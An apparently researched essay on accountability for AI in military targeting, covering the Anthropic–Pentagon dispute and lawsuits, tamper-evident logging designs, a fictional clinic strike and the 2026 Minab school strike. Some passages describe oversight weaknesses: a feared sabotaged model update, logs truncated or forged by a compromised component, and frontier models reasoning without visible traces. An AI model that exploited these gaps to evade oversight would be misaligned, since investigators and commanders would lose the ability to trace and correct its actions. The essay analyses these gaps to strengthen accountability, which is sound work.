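Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to lift its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing business with the company.

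The government's main argument was about who has authority over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues that a company may decline the Pentagon's business but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Under Secretary Emil Michael added that Anthropic had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war.

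Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, denied ever objecting to a particular operation, and offered to help replace Claude if the Pentagon preferred another supplier.

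The court record shows that Anthropic had little veto power. Its limits were purely contractual. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the model was in service. The government later dropped its claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss the sabotage.

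### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process, and exceeded its authority under a statute aimed at sabotage by an adversary. Lin noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

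The federal appeals court in Washington considered Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under a 2018 procurement-security law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court declined to suspend the designation, citing the danger of judges managing the supply of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorised.

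On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Lin's judgment is directed at the broader measures, including the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

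### Are supplier limits a proper check on orders?

Anthropic's two limits were never designed to stop unlawful orders and are poorly suited to it. They forbid some lawful conduct, because the law of war does not ban autonomous weapons as such, yet they would permit the strike on the clinic, because a human approved the target. The Pentagon's phrase "any lawful use" formally excludes unlawful orders, but it lets the Pentagon decide what is lawful, using facts the supplier never sees.

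A supplier is also in a much weaker position than a subordinate to judge an order. A soldier sees a particular task, owes duties under military law and can face a court-martial for refusing wrongly, whereas a company writes general terms months in advance and mainly risks losing a customer. It can relax its terms to keep that customer, and if it doesn't, a competitor may supply the software instead. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and on the day of the deadline OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon.

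Michael described an arrangement in which officers telephone the company for permission. That would be the worst form of supplier limit, because it would let an executive with no command authority make a decision about a live operation, and would blur responsibility further if the executive said yes. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits. Hegseth's objection to a private veto is sound in principle, but it poorly describes what Anthropic had.

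Supplier limits are more useful as warnings than as restrictions. The developer knows how its model fails, so a commander who uses the model for a task the developer has publicly called unsafe can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen the result. This is true even if the supplier can't enforce the limit, and the decision stays with the armed forces.

The September ruling may discourage suppliers from building refusal into their models. A model that declines manifestly unlawful orders will sometimes decline an order that the Pentagon considers lawful. Katsas said the department could reasonably fear something close to this. Suppliers would be safer if the Pentagon specified in the contract which orders the software must stop or escalate, and who may override it. Refusing those orders would then be an authorised function of the product, and the officers who wrote the specification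 would be accountable for anything it omitted.

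## Records that show who ordered what, and on what basis

Nobody can hold an officer to account for a strike without knowing what the officer saw and did. In a headquarters without AI, investigators piece this together from radio logs, messages and witnesses, whose memories may differ. Software can record most of this information automatically, but only if its designers decide beforehand what to keep.

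### What an investigator needs

For the strike on the clinic, an investigator would need to know:

- who had authority to approve it, who had delegated that authority, and when it expired;
- the commander's exact words, and the exact task that reached the battery;
- which version of the model ran, and with which settings;
- which images, sensor readings and registers it used, and how old they were;
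- what the approving officer's screen showed;
- what warnings anyone gave, and who received them;
- which other targets, weapons or times the software or the staff rejected;
- how long the officer spent on the nomination, and how many more were waiting; and
- what the legal adviser said, and on what facts.

What the screen showed needs its own entry because the database behind it usually holds more than the officer sees. Suppose an analyst wrote a note a month earlier that the building had become a clinic. The note is evidence against the officer if it appeared on the screen, but if it stayed in another database, it is evidence against whoever should have connected the two databases.

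The article on The Cove suggests an easy first step. At the targeting board, the operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag for doubtful data, and the commander would acknowledge each item by name. The flag would mark models supplied by an ally or recently updated by a developer, and training data of unknown origin. It would require fuller documentation and could trigger a review afterwards, but it would not stop the strike. Reading the items aloud gives better evidence that the commander took them in than showing them on a display. It does not record what else was on the screen or which alternatives the software discarded.

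It also matters who writes each record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts a test from professional auditing, under which anyone making a claim about an AI system should first name the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding whether it is true. Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot does not meet this test. Investigators could check a more specific claim, such as that every missile the brigade fired in March followed an authorised officer's approval naming its target. One proven exception would disprove this claim, while confirming it would require a complete record of launches and a matching approval for each. If either were missing, investigators might be unable to tell whether the claim was true.

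### Signatures and chained logs

Digital signatures can protect log entries as well as orders. A valid signature shows only that somebody with the officer's key signed the exact entry. If the officer left the terminal unlocked, the signature doesn't show who clicked.

A signature protects one entry, but somebody could still remove or reorder entries. A hash-chained log guards against this by putting a fingerprint of each entry into the next one. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from the text, and changing a single character produces a completely different code. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling and logging what AI agents do, uses the formula

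hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ means joining the two together, and H is the function that computes the new fingerprint.

Suppose the clinic is entry 17 of 40, and somebody later changes the officer's review time from 12 seconds to 82. The fingerprint of entry 17 changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 18. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every fingerprint from 17 to 40, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The chain offers little protection if one party controls all of it. The usual remedy is to send the latest fingerprint regularly to an outsider, who can expose any later rewriting. *Mandato* adds trusted timestamps to these fingerprints, so an auditor can verify the log without trusting whoever runs the system.

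Deleting the end of a log is easier than altering the middle. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes a logger for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, and reports that its chain check accepts an empty log or one missing its last entries. With hourly checkpoints, the brigade could lose the records of the whole hour in which the officer reviewed all forty nominations, and the remaining chain would still pass the check. With a checkpoint every minute, it would usually lose at most one approval at the pace of one every ninety seconds.

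Cryptography cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, so Zhao compares the system's log with one that the system does not write. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the user, and the mail gateway shows that the email went out. But the separate server that issues permissions has no record of permission for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the claim. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration, so Zhao classes the case as undecidable.

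A missile battery already has a record of its launches that is independent of the command log, because somebody counts the missiles. If the battery has fired 41 missiles and the log contains 40 orders, an order is missing. An approval should probably also name the coordinates, weapon and time, so that nobody can reuse it for another strike.

### A record for the clinic

The investigator might find the following record for the clinic. Each entry has a named writer, and the officer who approved the strike controls none of them.

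| Item | Entry for nomination 17 of 40 | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's order | "Neutralise the enemy air-defence units in Sector 4"; signed by the brigade commander at 05:10 | Commander's device |
| Authority | Approving officer may approve strikes on radars and launchers in Sector 4 until 18:00 | Division headquarters |
| Settings | Nominate buildings that score 0.80 or more; allow 90 seconds for each; signed by the brigade commander at 05:20 | Commander's device |
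| Model | Version 3.2, in service for two days; known to confuse rooftop equipment with antennas | Software office |
| Data | Satellite image, 11 days old; radio signal within 600 metres; current register of protected sites | Data service |
| Screen | Small image, label "radar", score 0.94, expected civilian deaths 0 | Display recorder |
| Warning | "Possible clinic at this address"; appeared at 06:41:08, dismissed at 06:41:10 | Display recorder |
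| Alternative | Drone could photograph the building within 25 minutes; officer did not select it | Planning software |
| Review | Opened at 06:41:07, approved at 06:41:19; full image unopened; 23 nominations waiting | Display recorder |
| Legal advice | Lawyer cleared radars as a category at 06:05; did not see this building | Legal adviser |
| Task sent | One missile at the nominated coordinates; battery confirmed receipt at 06:41:25 | Battery |
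| Chain | Fingerprint of entry 16; checkpoint sent outside the brigade at 06:42 | Log server |

These entries are evidence that the officer approved the strike recklessly. The officer received a warning that the building might be a clinic, could have had a new photograph within half an hour, and approved the strike after 12 seconds. Changing a few entries would lead an investigator to a different person.

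| Entry | Reckless approval | Reasonable mistake | Data failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of protected sites | Warned of a possible clinic | Current, with no match | No match, because the clinic's entry had failed to load |
| Image | 11 days old, unopened | One day old, opened, no sign of a clinic | Opened; dated yesterday but taken 14 months ago |
| Time spent | 12 seconds | 85 seconds | 85 seconds |
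| Other checks | None | An analyst with separate sources agreed | An analyst with the same image agreed |
| Who has to explain | Approving officer | Perhaps nobody | Whoever ran the register and the image feed |

In the last two cases, the officer sees the same screen and acts the same way, so an investigator with only the officer's log could not tell them apart and might wrongly close the case as an unavoidable accident. The data service's records distinguish them by showing that an entry failed to load and an image carried the wrong date. If the data service had reported those failures to the commander and the commander had continued the strikes, the commander would have to explain that decision too.

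Even in the reckless case, the officer might argue in defence that the same warning had appeared on thirty of the forty nominations and that everyone had learned to dismiss it. Investigators could check this against the other thirty-nine entries. If it was true, the officer would still have to answer for the 12 seconds, but the people who designed the warning and left it that way would share the blame. Investigators should therefore look at the whole list, even when only one strike went wrong.

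### Two architectures from 2026

Two designs from 2026 would build records like these into the command system. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) start from the concern that a company can influence what armed forces do if they depend on its model. The supplier can change what the model refuses to do, update it at an awkward moment or withdraw it. If only the supplier can inspect the model's workings, the armed forces may also be unable to work out why it suppressed an output.

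Their solution is to treat the model as a replaceable part inside software that the state owns. Incoming data first receives a label for its source and reliability. One or more models then produce summaries or options, but no executable commands. State-owned software chooses which model handles which task, applies the state's rules and sends the result to a human for authorisation. A final layer logs the model, version, prompts, rules triggered, human interventions and outcome, and allows a quick return to an earlier version. Wei and Shu argue that human authority requires four properties:

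- Contestability: authorised staff can reject or override an output without disrupting the work. The officer could reject the clinic while the other 39 nominations went ahead.
- Traceability: staff can see which model, version, data and rules shaped an output.
- Escalation: ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to a higher level of review.
- Non-self-execution: a model's output cannot directly trigger the use of force.

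Traceability is the most useful of these properties because it gives the officer the information while there is still time to spare the clinic. The others are easy to satisfy on paper. An officer who approves forty targets with one click satisfies non-self-execution. An escalation rule that calls in a second authority may miss a clinic that the software has confidently labelled a radar. Contestability can at least be measured, since a log would show how often people reject nominations and what happens to those people afterwards.

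Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual, not experimental. They withhold their system's inner workings as trade secrets, so nobody could build or test it from the paper alone.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes for AI agents in general, is much more detailed. In a military operation it would work as follows:

1. The armed forces enter the software in an independent registry. The entry ties it to a legal person, in this case the defence department, and to a defined state of the model.
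2. Officers write the mission plan as a "smart legal instrument", which pairs paragraphs of an ordinary order with rules that a computer can check. The officer who approves the plan goes on record as having set its scope.
3. Before each act, a component called the legal interlock confirms that the running software is the registered version, then checks the act against the rules. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a named human or forward it to the "control plane", a system that holds the current rules and permissions.
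4. The interlock sends the control plane a record of the software's identity, the rule and its version, the verdict, the time and a fingerprint of the data.

If a human approves an escalated act, the interlock carries out exactly what that person saw. For especially grave acts, the plan can split a cryptographic key between several officers, so that a strike cannot proceed until, for example, both the commander and the legal officer have agreed. This would prove that each of them approved. The paper concedes that it would not prevent someone from approving without thinking, but it would record who approved.

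AULA's standard record would not be enough in the clinic case, because it contains only a fingerprint of the data. Investigators could use the fingerprint to confirm that an image produced later is the one the software used, but not to restore a deleted image. AULA therefore offers an optional encrypted recording of the data, which its designers compare to an aircraft's flight recorder. This recording should be compulsory for strikes. Armed forces should be careful about copying aviation's rules on access, which generally reserve cockpit voice recordings for accident investigations unless an authority decides otherwise. Such protection encourages crews to speak freely, but it could also keep the best evidence out of a court-martial.

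At least part of AULA exists as working software. Its developers are running simulations at a supercomputing centre to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without it, but have not published results. The paper uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone as its military example and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. The most similar tested system it cites is the Flinders Harness, a layer of fixed rules around language models that advise the public sector. The harness improved all four models in a test with about 12,600 scored responses, but its developers do not recommend it for agents that act on their own, so the test is weak evidence about software that nominates targets.

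### Following a command back to its source

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) built and tested a non-military system that does part of this work. Every command carries its sender's signature and cites the messages that prompted it. In the brigade, the battery's task would cite the officer's approval, the approval would cite the nomination, and the nomination would cite the image and the commander's order. An investigator could follow these citations backwards and distinguish the person who originated a harmful instruction from those who only relayed it.

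Audita then reruns the incident without one command to see whether the harm would still have occurred. If two commands were each enough to cause the harm, Audita gives each sender a responsibility score of one half. A halt that a supervisor should have sent but didn't can also count as a cause. In tests on language models that solved school mathematics problems together, Audita's errors in assigning responsibility were about a third of the standard method's. On a set of cases modelled on real robot accidents, it identified the causes the researchers had planted and assigned no responsibility for genuine accidents.

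At least two of its assumptions would not hold in a headquarters. It assumes that all influence passes through the recorded channel, but a commander could telephone the targeting cell and tell it to hurry, which would leave no trace. It also assumes that the system can rerun each participant exactly, which is possible for some software but not for an approving officer.

Du and Chen separate involvement from culpability, and Audita finds someone culpable only if they broke a duty entered in the system beforehand. This protects people who followed the rules, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes them. If the brigade's rules require officers to open every image but don't limit the pace of approvals, the system could find the officer culpable but not the commander who allowed too little time.

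### Is software easier to trace than a staff?

Filler argues that AI can make command more traceable. He says human decisions under stress have always been opaque because they depend on memory, fear and incomplete information, whereas software can record which information it processed and which options it ruled out. In his view, this record would provide evidence for holding commanders to account and would not excuse them.

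There is a good case for keeping detailed logs. Accounts of the Patriot launch that killed Lieutenant White in 2003 still disagree about whether anyone ordered it, and a complete log of commands would probably have settled the question. A log could also list the buildings that scored just below the threshold for being shown to an officer, including any real radar the officer never saw. A human analyst who had dismissed the same building might not remember it a week later. In the dispute over Lavender, a record of review times would show whether officers really spent twenty seconds on each person. According to The Cove's article, the Israeli military has not documented its procedures well enough to withstand independent review, even if they were adequate.

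But Filler's argument compares good logging with poor human record-keeping, even though a human staff can keep minutes and software can run with its logging switched off. Filler himself insists that traceability is not accountability, since it only lets people reconstruct an output.

Some logs will never reach an investigator. Armed forces will classify target records because they reveal sources and methods, and other logs will be lost when equipment burns or storage fills up. Many of the logs that survive will go unread because there are too many of them. At 5,000 nominations a day, a month produces 150,000 records, and spending ten minutes on each would occupy about twelve people for a year. A small random sample would still reveal bad habits. If officers approved one nomination in ten without opening the image, a sample of fifty approvals would have a 99.5 per cent chance of including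 at least one such case.

Even a complete record of clicks does not show whether the officer understood the image. In the sample record, the image was open for 85 seconds, during which the officer might have studied the roof or answered a telephone call. A written sentence about what the officer sees in the image would be better evidence, but at twenty seconds each, forty sentences would take more than thirteen minutes of the hour.

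The model's explanations are even weaker evidence. If a language model writes "radar, because of the rooftop antenna", that reason is plausible but may not be what led to the label. The text some models write while working towards an answer may not settle the matter either, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Investigators could test the explanation by erasing the antenna from the image and running the same version of the model again. If the label stayed "radar", the antenna was probably not the deciding reason. They can do this only if somebody has preserved that version and its settings. The explanation is still worth keeping as evidence of what the officer read, because a false but convincing reason may help the officer's defence.

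### Who holds the log

Operators leave a detailed record because they work on the system that keeps the log. Senior commanders mostly work outside that system, and may set the pace in a meeting and ask for more targets by telephone. Filler warns that leaders can claim a lack of knowledge, control or evidence, which pushes accountability downwards. A log that covers only the targeting cell would make this easier, because it would record the approving officer's actions in detail but none of the commander's.

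The system can correct some of this by requiring a signed order to change the review time, the threshold or the size of the cell, as in the settings entry of the sample record. It should also record which error reports went to the commander and whether the commander opened them. People will still be able to avoid the record by giving instructions over the telephone, but a call cannot change a setting that requires a signature.

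The commander must also be unable to alter or hide the log, so the brigade shouldn't hold the only copy. A supplier that runs the system shouldn't hold it either, because it has its own faults to hide. Wei and Shu would give the log to the state. That would remove the dependence on the supplier, but the state includes the generals whose decisions the log might expose.

*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further by requiring a registry independent of the organisations whose systems it lists. Whoever runs a control plane would also owe a court or regulator duties to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the records, and no contract could remove those duties. However, the paper allows an organisation to run the control plane for its own systems without a duty of impartiality, and it leaves open whether the registry must be independent of those who run the control planes. It also acknowledges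 that a compromised interlock could forge or suppress its own records. A defence ministry that ran both the interlocks and the control plane could therefore still omit records that embarrassed it.

The log can hold a general accountable only if a copy is kept by someone the general cannot command, promote or dismiss, such as a judge or an inspector who reports to the legislature. This outsider can hold cryptographic fingerprints of the records instead of the records themselves, which reduces the risk to secrecy. The system should add a random number to each record before fingerprinting it, so that nobody can recover the coordinates by trying every possibility. Suppose the system combines the fingerprints of forty records in pairs, then combines the results in the same way until one remains. An investigator can then check the record of one target, such as a clinic, against that final fingerprint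 using at most six other fingerprints, without learning the other 39 targets.

Fingerprints prove only that a record is genuine, so the outsider also needs a way to obtain the record. An encrypted copy could be stored outside the chain of command, with the key divided among the armed forces, a military judge and the legislature's inspector so that any two of them could open it. After a credible report of civilian deaths, the judge and the inspector would have to open it, even without the commander's agreement.

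## The 2026 strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and a US intelligence database still listed it as a military site. Minab is the closest real case to the fictional clinic, but the records of who saw what are still secret. Most public knowledge of the decision comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

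### The missiles and the dead

The physical evidence points to the United States, though President Trump at first blamed Iran. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security in March, notes that a video found by the investigative group Bellingcat shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the naval base next door on the same day. Missile fragments were also consistent with a Tomahawk, and no other country in the war appears to operate Tomahawks.

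The Just Security analysis counts three missiles, while later reports count two. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into an interior prayer room and called parents to come and collect them. The second missile hit that room. It isn't clear whether anyone could have stopped the second missile after seeing the result of the first, or whether Central Command had programmed all the missiles beforehand.

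Published counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182, including 120 to 168 children. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final figure of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of those pupils, 73 were boys, although most reports call it a girls' school. Iranian state media gave higher totals in March, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported as at least 175 dead and KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* as 168 children and 14 teachers. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg investigation that counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

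### How the school stayed on the target list

Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the school building and the base, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. Just Security adds that the walls were blue and pink and that the school's online presence went back years.

An intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors had flagged long-standing deficiencies by 2020. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees both. Staff reviewed the Minab site several more times without correcting the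 entry.

"Outdated imagery" may understate what went wrong. The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. According to Erfan's summary, a satellite picture from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, even the old imagery showed a school, and either nobody looked at it closely or nobody who looked could change the database. A commentary from RUSI puts the age of the targeting data at roughly nine years, which would date it to about 2017, so it may predate those visible signs of a school.

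Early accounts also disagreed about what the Americans thought they were hitting. One person told the *Washington Post* that the building was on the target list as a factory and had been approved as a target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not say whether the military had confused the two. Later reporting mostly describes a naval facility. An investigator would need the original target list entry to determine whether the missile hit the wrong building or the building was wrongly labelled, because each error would lead the investigation to different people.

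### The approvals and the ignored warnings

The naval complex was probably a "deliberate target", which planners select in advance, rather than one that software found that morning. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Central Command keeps a target list, built up over decades, that military lawyers examine. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers recheck the targets and can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has said publicly whether they asked for this comparison before the Minab strike.

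US doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone at Central Command ordered it.

The most serious allegation is that warnings reached commanders and were ignored. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN that senior officials received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". In a later CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen reports that two sources attributed the decision to ignore the warnings to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

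The rush is hard to excuse if planning took weeks, as 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) objected in a July letter. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, but fixed sites on an old list could have been checked long before the strikes. If an analyst needed an hour to compare one site with a current image and a public map, 25 analysts could check a thousand sites in one forty-hour week.

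Central Command may not have had 25 spare analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The order for an extensive assault also came late, in the last days of February, according to Erfan's summary. But if the sources are right that commanders ignored the warnings, those commanders could have left the stale targets for the second day, since the school and the naval building would still have been there.

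### "Humans, not AI"

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign gave Albergotti the first detailed account of AI's role in the strike. They said human analysts were to blame, not AI. Six months later, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review gave Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis.

| | Albergotti's sources, March | Bloomberg's sources, September, in Erfan's summary |
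|---|---|---|
| Origin of the error | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | Old intelligence and old imagery, with a correction stuck in an unconnected system |
| Role of AI | Unlikely to make this error, and might have prevented it | Staff relied on Maven too heavily under time pressure |
| Role of staffing | Not raised | Cuts removed most of the people who worked to prevent civilian harm |

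These accounts are more compatible than they look, because both trace the mistake to human intelligence work done long before the strike. According to the September account, some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. AI could therefore have contributed to the school's destruction even if it did not nominate the school as a target. If people skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it, a log of Maven's recommendations alone might not reveal that error of omission.

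Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) also argues that "human error" is too simple a label. When DIA information is old, intelligence officers are supposed to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery and uses Maven to highlight what its analysts should look at. An officer may therefore make the final mistake after software has highlighted certain images. This is plausible, but it assumes that somebody consulted the imagery through Maven, and there is no public evidence of that.

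Claims about language models are even weaker. The Decoder repeats the claim that Anthropic's Claude, working in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is hard to reconcile with a list of fixed sites that Central Command had kept for years, unless "suggested" means sorted or ranked. Bo (2026) relies on *New York Times* reporting to conclude, in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, that Claude was unlikely to be the main cause.

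It is well established that American missiles struck a working school whose civilian use was visible in satellite images. There is fairly strong evidence that the 2019 note exists, because separate news organisations reported it and two letters from senators treat it as credible. The claims about ignored warnings and misplaced trust in Maven come from unnamed officials, some of whom may have an interest in blaming commanders, software or budget cuts instead of their own agency.

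### Nine months without a report

News of American responsibility came out within a week. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) dates the first report to 5 March, and The New York Times (2026) described the preliminary finding of a targeting mistake on 11 March. The Pentagon then gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command and has not released the general's name.

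That general submitted a report to Central Command in April. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Trump told reporters at a press conference in June, "Mistakes are made; a war is nasty", as quoted in NTD's *Senators Seek to Tie Hegseth’s Travel Funding*. In July he doubted that a conclusive report was possible, and suggested without evidence that pictures of American missile fragments might be AI-generated.

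After a notable strike, analysts normally carry out a three-stage damage assessment, and in the third stage the DIA reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen also found that nobody had ordered that stage by early July, and that Central Command had let only a handful of officers read the investigators' interviews. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the delay since April reflected failures going back years. Even if the official is right, the restriction kept commanders who were still bombing Iran from learning from the interviews.

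In October, Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it. No discipline, prosecution or payment to the families appears to have followed. Rona (2026) wrote in *The Iranian School Strike* in March that the Pentagon had conceded responsibility, but in May a lawmaker complained to its leaders that it still had not.

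### Which law could reach whom

Lawyers mostly agree that the strike was unlawful but disagree about whether it was a crime. Just Security finds that the strike breached the rule on precautions regardless of what anyone believed, because the target was fixed, the US could observe it freely and the site's use had changed a decade earlier. Human Rights Watch (2026) calls it a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to Crust News, the mission judged the failure to correct the database to be worse than simple negligence. The State Department dismissed the mission's report as lacking credibility.

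The International Criminal Court is an unlikely venue, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for this case, or the UN Security Council could refer the case, but the United States could veto a referral. American war-crimes law requires intent and exempts collateral damage and lawful attacks. It also lets the secretaries of defence and state advise the Justice Department on any prosecution, so Hegseth could advise on a case involving his own decisions.

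Just Security considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military code, a more realistic charge. The prosecutor would have to prove that a specific service member had a specific duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor would not have to prove intent to hit a school. Dereliction is a much less serious offence than a war crime.

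Somebody at the DIA presumably had a duty to keep the Minab entry correct. If that person was in uniform and ignored a request to change it, Article 92 could apply. It would not apply to a civilian, who would more likely face dismissal or another workplace penalty. The defence in either case would be that the 2019 note never reached the official database, and that the agency's managers had known about the database's faults for years. The general who then ran the DIA lost his job, but Cohen links this to an assessment of earlier strikes that contradicted Trump, not to Minab.

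The analyst who wrote the note deserves the least blame. Whether the analyst should have done more depends on whether there was any other channel for raising the concern. In July, Senator Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for raising such concerns and what happens to a target afterwards, and requested answers by 14 August. If no procedure existed, whoever ran the system without one is at fault.

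The officers who prepared and approved the strike are easier to connect to it. According to KSL's report, Central Command created the coordinates from the DIA's old data. US doctrine requires targeting officers to use current information from all sources, and Just Security says the officers, their lawyers and the commander share that duty. A lawyer who reviewed a file marked "naval facility" would probably have seen nothing wrong. An officer who knew the file was seven years old and had time to check it could plausibly be prosecuted. But if senior commanders received the warnings and the officer did not, prosecuting the officer would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone.

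Bo goes further, arguing that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She says the failures at Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff at least accepted the risk. Her argument, written in March, seems too strong for staff who may have trusted a database they had always used. It fits the commanders better, now that CNN has reported the warnings. Suppose a commander knew that the data for 1,000 targets were years old, and one such site in 500 had since passed into civilian use. The commander should then have expected about two civilian buildings on the list.

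In March, Just Security wrote that command responsibility was unlikely to work unless commanders had been specifically warned about the misclassification. It applied the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors, not the stricter one for military commanders. The reported warnings only partly meet that condition, because they concerned the age of the intelligence and did not mention a school. As in the clinic case, there may also have been no crime by a subordinate, which would help the commanders. A dereliction charge avoids this problem, because a court-martial could simply ask whether a commander had a duty to re-vet the targets and chose not to. CNN has not named the commanders, and Central Command, which approved the strike, has held the report on it since April.

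### The officials who cut the civilian-harm staff

In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian casualties, and later hired about 166 people to carry it out, according to Crootof. Hegseth dismantled most of the units doing this work after he took office in 2025. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm staff across the department fell by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and the team at Central Command fell from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The Daily Beast notes that the offices still exist because Congress approved them and the Pentagon can't close them completely, so the legal requirement remains formally in place.

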